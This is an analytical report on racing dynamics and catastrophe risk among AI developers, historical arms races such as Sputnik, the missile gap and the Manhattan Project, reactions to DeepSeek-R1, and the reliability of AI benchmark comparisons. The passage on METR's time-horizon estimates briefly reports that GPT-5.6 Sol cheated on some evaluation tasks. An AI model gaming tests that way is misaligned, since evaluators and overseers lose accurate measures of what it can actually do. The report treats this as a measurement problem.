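Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the fall that a common rule would achieve. But if companies already take full account of the danger they create, removing the contest only lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the total fall from 75% to 6%. The two estimates average 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the estimates are 69% and 20%, with an average of 44%.

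None of these figures measures the pressure on real companies. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. He then set how strongly the prize rewards speed to produce that half, so the contest accounts for whatever the other motives can't explain. The model also leaves out income from customers, which might lead companies to do much more than 0.33% even without a prize. The model does show that the two pressures reinforce each other, so no single percentage describes the contest's share.

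The research share also depends on the number of companies, falling from 50% with three to 11% with two. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) also finds that dividing an industry among more firms increases speed and reduces safety. However, it holds the industry's total resources fixed, while Gan gives each new company its own computing power.

Gan finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them published every capability finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each company's research would advance everyone's systems and increase the danger. In the two-step race described earlier, by contrast, sharing one result made the follower work harder. The difference is that the companies in that race could still keep the final result to themselves.

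In this model, if one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The company that slowed down has little chance of the prize, so each of the others is more likely to win it and has more to lose from a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter as much as it would if the rule applied to all three. The companies know about the restraint from the start and can't change their own speed later, so the model leaves out the problem of companies waiting for each other to stop.

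## What did Sputnik and the missile gap do to American effort?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and radio amateurs around the world could hear its signal. The missile gap, by contrast, was a mistaken belief, common in the United States from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union would soon have many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Both made Americans think they were behind.

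Emery-Xu and colleagues used the two episodes to illustrate their model of dangerous races. In their reading, the space race began because both sides could see they were close, and the missile build-up began because the United States privately feared it was far behind. To test this, we need to know what Americans believed at each date and how much of their effort was already under way.

### Work that began before Sputnik

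President Eisenhower had given ICBMs the highest national priority in 1955, and the first test flight of the Atlas missile had failed in June 1957. Bair's *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States* describes the whole period from 1952 to 1965 as one of extreme urgency. In late 1957 the United States was due to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Those figures come from the journalist Fred Kaplan's chapter in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection edited by Bird and Bird, two retired CIA analysts.

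The first American satellite, Explorer 1, also owed little to new effort. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Eisenhower had not treated speed as important, and gave the delayed Vanguard satellite project more priority after Sputnik. But a Vanguard rocket exploded in December. Explorer 1 reached orbit on 31 January 1958 on an Army rocket whose main stages had flown in 1956, which the government let the Army use for a satellite only after Sputnik. Anyone who judged effort by launches would have mistaken what was mostly earlier work for a sudden surge in effort.

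### What Sputnik added

Bird and Bird report that the United States responded to Sputnik and the Soviet ICBM test of August 1957 with new science and engineering studies, financial help for college students, and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. One of these was Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM that crews could fire at short notice. The Pentagon funded its development in 1958, according to *The Missile Next Door*, an extract in PopMatters from a history of the missile.

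| Date | Change | How much was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 1958 | The Defense Department sets up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | It took over many space and missile-defence projects that the armed services had already started |
| 1958 | The Pentagon funds Minuteman | A new programme, though it built on earlier work on solid fuel |
| September 1958 | Congress passes the National Defense Education Act, worth about $1 billion over four years | Mostly new money, though officials had worked on student aid before Sputnik |
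| October 1958 | The space agency NASA opens | It absorbed an older aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff |

Most of the money for space came later. NASA received about 0.5% of the federal budget in 1960. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and six weeks later President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon. By 1965 NASA's share had risen to more than 4%. Total federal spending on research and development peaked in 1964, at nearly 2% of GDP. Sputnik alone therefore explains the new institutions better than the size of their budgets.

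### How 500 bombers became 500 missiles

In November 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast in a joint report, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviet Union could have 500 working ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. Kaplan's chapter says they had no solid evidence for this.

Before Sputnik, Air Force analysts predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 long-range bombers, partly because of an air show in 1955. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says that the Soviets apparently flew the same ten aircraft past the reviewing stand in different formations, though Kaplan treats this as unconfirmed. CIA economists then noticed from the numbers on the bombers' tails that the factory built them in batches of five, not ten, which halved the estimated output. After Sputnik, according to Kaplan, Air Force analysts replaced the bombers in their forecast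 with missiles and kept the figure of 500.

Soviet leaders encouraged the error. In February 1959 Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. But the first model was too cumbersome to be much use as a weapon, and the Soviets deployed it at only four launchers, as American analysts concluded in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* of October 1963.

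By 1959 there were hints that the Soviets had few missiles. A panel of experts had expected them to test 30 to 40 ICBMs by that summer, but they had tested 25. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. But American spy planes had not covered most of the Soviet Union, so the lack of sightings could mean either that there were few missiles or that the planes had not flown over them.

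The table shows how many launchers the agencies thought the Soviet Union had, or would have, in mid-1961. The true number was 4. The August 1960 figures are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 figures are from the State Department Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and the rest are from Bird and Bird.

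| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Low end of the range | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |

Two new sources brought the estimates down. In spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his American and British handlers that the gap was a hoax. That summer, satellite photographs showed two real ICBM complexes under construction, which taught analysts what to look for and let them rule out many suspected sites. In September the agencies also cut their forecast for mid-1963 from 150–300 launchers to 75–125, and the Soviets turned out to have 91.

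### Did the build-up slow once the gap proved false?

Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and increased the missile programme soon after taking office. *Promise and Power* (Shapley, 2013) describes two decisions to speed up Polaris, the submarine-launched missile, on 30 January and 28 March 1961. In the second, Kennedy raised the planned fleet to 29 submarines with 464 missiles. The agencies had not yet revised their estimate, but in February the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters at a background briefing that he saw no missile gap. Belief in the gap therefore can't fully explain the March increase.

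The September revision did not reverse the build-up. McNamara's proposals for the next budget, in the National Security Archive's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), are dated two days after the new estimate. He had circulated a draft in August, so he might not have had time to change it. But a month later Smith recorded, in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*, that McNamara was still recommending 100 Minutemen at protected, dispersed sites, 50 mobile ones and 6 more Polaris submarines.

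His reasons help explain why. He rejected a small force meant only to deter an attack, because deterrence might fail and the United States would then need to strike back at important military targets. He also rejected a force large enough for a full first strike. The size of a force between these two depended on the number of targets and how many American missiles would survive an attack. It did not have to shrink in proportion to the number of Soviet ICBMs, especially as the Soviet Union also had bombers and submarines that could reach the United States.

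Without the revision, the build-up might have been larger. LeMay, the Air Force's chief of staff, wanted more, and complained in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that McNamara's proposals for some weapons were well below what the services had recommended. Bird and Bird also say the new estimate gave officials a firmer basis for planning weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963.

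The clearest sign of restraint came two years later, when officials were debating where to stop, long after they knew that the United States was ahead. Gordon (1963), in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, questioned whether the country needed more than the 950 Minutemen approved for deployment by mid-1966, and proposed changes that would cut $571 million from the funds requested for 1965. Even so, 950 was about three times the 250 to 350 launchers that American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1965, according to another extract from the 1963 estimate published by the Office of the Historian.

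### Checking the missile counts

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that when the United States learnt of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and that the American total passed 1,000 by 1965.

| Claim | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 4 Soviet missiles in 1961 | Right as a count of launchers, but analysts established it later. In September 1961 they believed there were 10–25. |
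| 40 American missiles in 1961 | Plausible, since the 1957 schedule called for 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961, but a schedule is not a count. |
| Over 1,000 American missiles by 1965 | Too early if it means missiles in service. The plan was for 950 Minutemen by mid-1966, and the thousandth entered service in 1967. It could be right for missiles built. |

These errors matter less than what the counts measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled races to develop a new technology, which they distinguish from competitions to build more of an existing weapon. Going from 40 missiles to 1,000 is mostly the second kind. Their model is also about how many precautions each side takes, which the number of missiles in silos doesn't measure.

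### Did private fear drive the missile build-up?

Khrushchev hoped that the United States would give up if it believed it was far behind. The race models partly support his reasoning. In the two-step race described earlier, a leader that wrongly believed it was one step behind would cut its effort by almost half, and it would slow down even if losing would harm it as much as winning would benefit it. But the United States, which was probably ahead in deployed missiles from 1959, sped up when it believed it was falling behind.

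Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this by saying that the Soviets never proved their claims, so the Americans knew their own strength but could only guess at the Soviets'. In the paper's model, a competitor in that position guesses correctly on average. But in February 1960 most American agencies agreed on a forecast for mid-1961 that was at least 35 times too high. The fear was also public, since officials leaked the estimates and politicians campaigned on them.

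A simpler explanation is that the United States could not safely drop out. The Executive Office of the President, drawing on the estimate of summer 1960, warned that by 1961 Soviet ICBMs would be "an extremely dangerous threat" to American bomber bases, unprotected missile sites and command posts. If a surprise attack could destroy the bombers on the ground, the obvious response was to put missiles where an attack couldn't reach them, such as in submarines or underground silos. The United States therefore had a reason to spend more when it believed it was behind, and it still needed such missiles after the count of Soviet launchers fell.

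### Was the space race a near-tie?

In 1957 the Soviet Union looked well ahead in space, though the gap looks small in hindsight because the first Soviet and American satellites went up less than four months apart. Sputnik II, launched that November, weighed about 500 kilograms and carried a dog, while Explorer 1, the first American satellite, weighed 14 kilograms. Americans increased their effort after learning that they were behind rather than level.

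The United States also had another contest to enter. In April 1961 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised Vice-President Johnson that the country had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first, because that would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had. If he was right, the Soviet lead would matter little in that contest. The situation resembles the version of Klein and Schmutzler's experiment with a separate prize in each period, where people who lost the first prize worked harder for the second. Kennedy's government could choose a goal distant enough to make the two sides roughly level again, which a company in a patent race usually can't do.

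Prestige explains why the government wanted to compete. A satellite works just as well if it is launched second, so the race makes little sense unless the prize was being seen to win. Public visibility then created the prize as well as showing each side where it stood.

### Budgets and elections

The agencies that made the estimates had a stake in the results. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would run, at the expense of the Army and Navy. The Air Force usually made the highest forecasts, and the Army and Navy made the lowest. The August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which served the short-term interests of the individual services, according to a CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection.

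Contractors and politicians also raised the alarm. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took Lanphier to confront the CIA's director. Some of the alarm therefore arose because people wanted more missiles, so we can't assume that a frightening estimate caused the bigger budget that followed it.

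But self-interest doesn't fully explain the estimates. In June 1961 the State Department, which didn't buy missiles, put the Soviet force at 75 to 125, higher than the majority's figure. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after the missile gap the United States underestimated future Soviet forces, which is hard to explain if the system always exaggerated. It seems more likely that interests had the most influence when there was little evidence. Every agency, including the Air Force, lowered its figure after seeing satellite photographs.

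### What the Soviets did when their weakness became public

The columnist Joseph Alsop leaked the new estimate within days, and in October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead. This is the closest example in the story to publishing a large gap.

At first the Soviets may have eased off. By October 1963 American analysts had identified 18 Soviet ICBM complexes, and the Soviets had begun all of them before December 1961. That fits the discouragement effect, but trouble with one of their new missiles would also explain it.

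The Soviets also took a risk in 1962, when Khrushchev sent some of their many shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach the United States. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to protect Cuba and how much he wanted to make up for his lack of ICBMs. If the second motive mattered, he behaved like the followers in the race models who gamble because steady work would take too long, except that his gamble endangered everyone. Later in the decade the Soviets built ICBMs quickly and caught up.

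### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also began with fear of a rival whose progress nobody could see. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP by 1944.

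Here too, news that the rival was behind came late and changed little. By the end of 1944, captured documents had shown American investigators that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and the project had already built most of its factories and was close to finishing. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left because the German threat had gone. The rest continued and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

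## How did governments and AI companies respond to DeepSeek-R1?

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train such models, lost about $590 billion of its market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Anyone could download and test R1, unlike the Soviet missile force. As with Sputnik, much of what looks like a response to R1 was already under way when it was released.

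### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed "on par with OpenAI-o1", then OpenAI's best widely available reasoning model. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, under a licence that let anyone copy, change or sell them. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words) for R1. OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount of output from o1, according to VentureBeat.

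The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), supports the claim in mathematics but not everywhere.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing computer code | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 in China. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from unnamed models, provided a more independent check. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model, after an adjustment for writing style.

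The famous cost of about $5.6 million is for DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek later turned into R1, not for R1 itself. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases the figure on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and leaves out earlier research and experiments. A later version of the R1 paper puts the cost of turning V3 into R1 at another $294,000.

The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from V3's design and training data that training should have taken about 2.5 million hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours on better chips and performed no better than V3. But Meta had released that model five months before V3, and training costs were falling quickly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued that V3's cost was roughly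 in line with the existing trend, though he had an interest in saying so because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

### How much of this was new?

*Reasoning Revealed* described a preview of R1 in November 2024 that did about as well as an early version of o1 on several tests, and reported that DeepSeek planned to release R1 openly. The cost of V3 had been public since December. But Nvidia's shares did not fall until 27 January, when DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's American download chart. Investors seem to have responded to the attention R1 was getting as well as to the facts about it.

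Some observers had also begun revising their estimates of the US–China gap before R1. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead, but by the end of that year he thought China had largely caught up. After R1, Amodei wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. Stanford University's AI Index later found that R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. R1 made a large gap less plausible, but observers still disagreed about whether China was several months behind or had caught up.

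### Who did what, and when had they planned it?

The table includes some announcements made just before R1, because people often count them as part of the response.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Planned before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft says it will spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June | Yes |
| 13 January | The Biden administration issues a rule limiting exports of AI chips worldwide | Yes |
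| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years | Yes, since nobody arranges such a project in a day |
| 23 January | President Trump orders his staff to write an AI action plan | Almost certainly, as part of replacing Biden's AI policy |
| 24 January | Meta announces capital spending of $60–65 billion for 2025 | Mostly, since it had told investors in October to expect a large increase |
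| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17%, then recover about half of the loss in percentage terms the next day | No |
| 27 January | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls R1 impressive and says OpenAI will "pull up some releases" | No |
| 27 January | Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry | No |
| 29 January | Amodei publishes an essay calling for stronger export controls | The essay was new, but he already supported controls |
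| 29 January | Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says it is too early to tell how R1 affects spending on infrastructure | No, but Meta kept its budget |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases the reasoning model o3-mini | Yes, it had announced this timing on 20 December |
| 4–6 February | Alphabet and Amazon announce capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for 2025 | Partly, since both had said in 2024 that spending would rise |
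| 17 February | President Xi meets Chinese business leaders, including DeepSeek's founder | Unclear |
| 24 February | Alibaba promises 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for AI and cloud computing over three years | Unclear |
| 6 March | China announces a state-backed technology fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan | Unclear, though its "AI Plus" policy dates from 2024 |
| 15 April | Nvidia discloses that it now needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Partly, since officials had discussed restricting it under Biden |
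| 5 August | OpenAI releases open-weight models, which anyone can download | Probably not |

The spending announcements are the easiest to mistake for responses to R1. Stargate came one day after R1 and Meta's budget four days after, but both had taken months of work. Alphabet and Amazon announced their budgets in their regular reports to investors, after Nvidia's share price fell. They could have changed the figures at the last minute, but neither gave R1 as the reason for spending more.

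A better test is what a company did differently later. In April Meta increased its 2025 budget to $64–72 billion, raising the midpoint by 9%. Even if R1 caused the whole increase, the change was small compared with the rise of more than $20 billion that Meta had announced in January. Meta attributed the increase to building more data centres and to higher expected hardware costs.

Altman's promise was a direct response to R1, but it was about when OpenAI would release models, not how hard it would work. There is little sign that the schedule changed much. OpenAI released o3-mini when it had said it would, but released the larger o3 only in April, after promising it for shortly after o3-mini.

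Companies changed their plans most clearly on open models. On 31 January Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about them. The Chinese company Baidu, whose founder had defended closed models, announced in February that it would open its main model. Both companies had seen from R1 that a free model could attract a large number of users.

### What kind of news was R1?

People learnt from R1 that a rival was closer than they had thought, that a method worked, and that capability was cheaper. We would expect a different response to each.

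If the main news was that China had nearly caught up, the two-step race suggests that the leaders should work harder. But DeepSeek had made its progress before January, so American companies that had followed its earlier releases had less reason to change their plans.

News about DeepSeek's method should matter most to companies that hadn't known how to build a reasoning model. OpenAI had demonstrated reasoning models in September 2024 but kept the details secret. DeepSeek explained that it had rewarded its model for correct final answers and let it develop its own way of reasoning. Starting from its V3 model, DeepSeek completed the final training runs in about 12 days on 512 chips. A company that already had a good model could afford to try the same thing. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Hugging Face began an open attempt to reproduce it.

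This kind of news can increase work on one method without increasing total effort, because researchers may drop other work to pursue it. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers, which gave followers something to copy.

The news about cost could have raised or lowered spending. Nvidia's investors apparently feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. But if a fixed amount of money buys more progress, each company has more reason to spend. If effort costs half as much for both firms in the race with one breakthrough, each firm's effort rises from 0.70 to 1.36 and its yearly spending from 0.24 to 0.47. Total spending hardly changes, because the race ends in about half the time. A higher budget after R1 could therefore mean that companies were responding to lower costs rather than to a closer rival.

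### Slowing the rival down

A company or government that sees a rival catching up can also try to hold it back. Amodei argued for export controls in his essay, and the American government required a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with its earlier rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

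Slowing a rival has quite different effects from working harder. Doubling one firm's cost of effort in the one-breakthrough race cuts that firm's effort from 0.70 to 0.39. The other firm also eases off, from 0.70 to 0.62, because its rival is less of a threat. Total effort falls by more than a quarter. Real export controls might have a weaker effect, since they also give China a reason to develop its own chips.

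But American policy was inconsistent. The Trump administration cancelled Biden's worldwide rule in May 2025 and said in July that it would allow H20 sales again, so the controls don't simply reflect how worried officials were about R1.

American companies and officials also objected to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek wrote in its paper that it didn't deliberately include such answers in the last stage of V3's basic training, but that web pages in its data contained many of them. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of distilling Anthropic's models. China denies such accusations, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

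The government also responded by publishing comparisons. Trump's July 2025 action plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to evaluate Chinese models. That September, CAISI found in its first report on DeepSeek that the company's models lagged behind the best American ones.

### What happened to the gap afterwards?

Many later estimates of the lag measure different things, which is partly why they seem to conflict. A national lag is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. An open-weight lag is how far the best models anyone can download trail the best closed ones, whatever country they come from. A cyber lag covers only skills such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

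Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag appeared to be only about two months. On CAISI's scale, the best American model had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so the American model would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

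Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its national figure of seven months covers a longer period, so the two don't conflict. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight lag on cyber skills alone at four to seven months.

| Source | What it compares | Gap | Earlier figure |
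|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average since 2023 | Not separated by year |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months in April 2026 | Not directly comparable |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average since January 2026 | 3 months on average in an earlier analysis |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills only | 4–7 months in mid-2026 | 6–10 months for most of 2025 |
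| Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Business Today | Chinese and American models | 2.7% in March 2026 | About zero in February 2025 |

The cyber lag narrowed while Epoch's open-weight lag grew slightly. Comparing the 2025 cyber figure with the 2026 general open-weight figure would wrongly suggest that the gap had halved. Stanford's percentage is a difference in scores based on users' votes, so converting it into months requires knowing how quickly scores rise. Estimates of the trend in the national gap differ too. In The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's figures show the gap widening, while those of the testing company Artificial Analysis show it staying roughly constant.

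Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a second shock in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American leaders had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, but K3 beat the leading American models in a website-coding test. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Associated Press reported that Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in July but ninth by mid-September.

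Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI continued to conflict in the autumn. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. Stanford had reported smaller gaps, which are hard to reconcile with that claim unless the two used different measures. In November the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months and said the United States had about seven times as much computing power as China. Later that month Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that China's lag could reach nine months.

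By December 2026, the most recent national estimates were close to the seven to ten months that Amodei had suggested for V3 in January 2025. The gap hadn't closed on most broad measures, although R1 and K3 had each made it look as if it had.

### How much extra effort did R1 cause?

If R1 had made the leading companies work much harder, the best models might have improved faster afterwards. Epoch AI found that progress did speed up, but dated the change to April 2024, nine months before R1. It also reports that the best score on its index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose by 4.4 points between o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, almost exactly that rate.

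This rules out a large, lasting jump in progress but not a small one. A 10% increase in the rate of progress would add 1.4 points in a year, about as much as the uncertainty in o1's score. Extra effort can also take more than a year to produce results, or merely keep progress steady as research gets harder.

The spending record supports the same conclusion. American companies had planned most of their 2025 increases before R1, and the later revisions had other plausible causes. R1 might have added a few percent to their spending that year, or nothing. A larger effect is more plausible in China, where R1 gave other companies a successful domestic rival and a method to copy. Alibaba announced its spending plan five weeks after R1's release, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the planned spending was new.

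R1 had a clearer effect on whether companies released their models openly than on how much effort they put into developing them. It helped persuade OpenAI and Baidu to release open models, and it gave American officials a stronger argument for restricting China's access to chips. Counting the announcements made in the weeks after R1 would greatly overestimate the extra effort it prompted, because the count would include Stargate and the big data-centre budgets, which were not responses to R1.

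## How well do published comparisons show who leads in AI?

Readers can usually use published comparisons to distinguish a leading AI company from one half a year behind, but the comparisons are much less reliable for ranking the top two or three. In September 2026, Epoch AI's index put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That gap represents less than two months of progress and is within the index's margin of error. The index also excludes anything the two companies had not yet released.

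### What the scores mean

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that estimates the capabilities of AI models and the difficulties of benchmarks together, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the way examiners compare students who took different exams.

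For example, an early ARC puzzle test has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Near that difficulty, a two-point lead adds about 10 percentage points to a model's expected score. But a model at 164 should score 98.0% and one at 166 should score 98.7%, so this test can no longer separate the leaders, and Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks.

The other main comparisons measure different things.

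| Comparison | What a score means | Main difficulty in ranking the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Overall performance on many benchmarks | The top scores are close and uncertain |
| METR's time horizon | The length of task, in a skilled person's time, that a model completes half the time | Few of the tasks are long enough |
| ARC-AGI-3 | How well a model copes with unfamiliar game-like environments | Results depend on the software around the model |
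| Chatbot Arena | How often visitors prefer a model's answers to a rival's | Developers can test many versions privately |

### From points to months

The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress. Epoch AI found that models that didn't reason in writing before answering improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, the same gap would equal four months. If progress speeds up, a lead can therefore shrink in time even if the gap in points stays the same.

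Another way to measure a lag is to find when the best model first reached the follower's score. Grok 4.5, which xAI released in July 2026, scored 153.9 on Epoch AI's scale. The best score had passed that level in December 2025, so Grok 4.5 was seven months behind. Dividing its distance from the top score by 14 points a year gives almost the same answer. Given the uncertainty in Grok 4.5's own score, the first estimate could be anywhere from five months to nearly eight, but xAI is behind throughout that range.

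The two methods disagree, however, about the top two in September. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a score of 166, Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 162. (Scores shift slightly as Epoch AI adds data, and another edition that month had the top two at 167 and 165.) Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, according to AFP. So Anthropic reached 164 two days before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI then led by seven weeks' worth of points. Because a company's score jumps with each release, whichever company released last will often be in front.

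### How sure can we be who is ahead?

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, just before it added Astra, the 90% intervals for the four highest-scoring models were each about six points wide. If Astra and Fable 5.1 had intervals of that width and their errors were independent, there would be about a 78% chance that Astra was really ahead. The 90% interval for the gap would run from Astra being two months behind to Astra being five months ahead.

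This probably overstates the uncertainty. Each interval shows the uncertainty in a model's distance from the two fixed points on the scale, and GPT-5.1, which is very close to one of them, has an interval only 2.3 points wide. Some of the error in the newest models' scores may therefore come from extending the scale beyond 150, which would move both leaders' scores in the same direction. If the two scores shared half of their variance, the chance that Astra was ahead would rise to about 86%. Epoch AI could resolve this by publishing an interval for the gap between them.

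Even a precise overall score wouldn't show who leads at a particular kind of work. In Lee's figures for software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. A lead in software engineering matters if companies use their own models to do AI research, much of which is programming. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the two models tied on both its general index and its coding-agent index, though Astra cost about 40% as much per task on the general index.

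Developers can also choose which results to report. For example, OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's best model at using a computer. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects others from independent leaderboards to limit this problem, but it acknowledges that developers can still tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, so those models may be further behind than they look.

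### When the method decides the score

On the day OpenAI released Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's memory.

The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between companies. The higher one may be closer to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's tools. On either figure, Astra was well ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30% in July. But a reader who compared one company's standard score with another's assisted score could easily get the order wrong.

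METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, or 4.6 doublings. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. If that still holds, the choice of scoring rule made a difference of about 23 points, or a year and a half of progress.

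The range is so wide partly because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. It warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, shows how much missing tasks can change an estimate. It estimates how long a task Astra can handle when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning, so its figures aren't comparable with METR's. The first estimate was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes.

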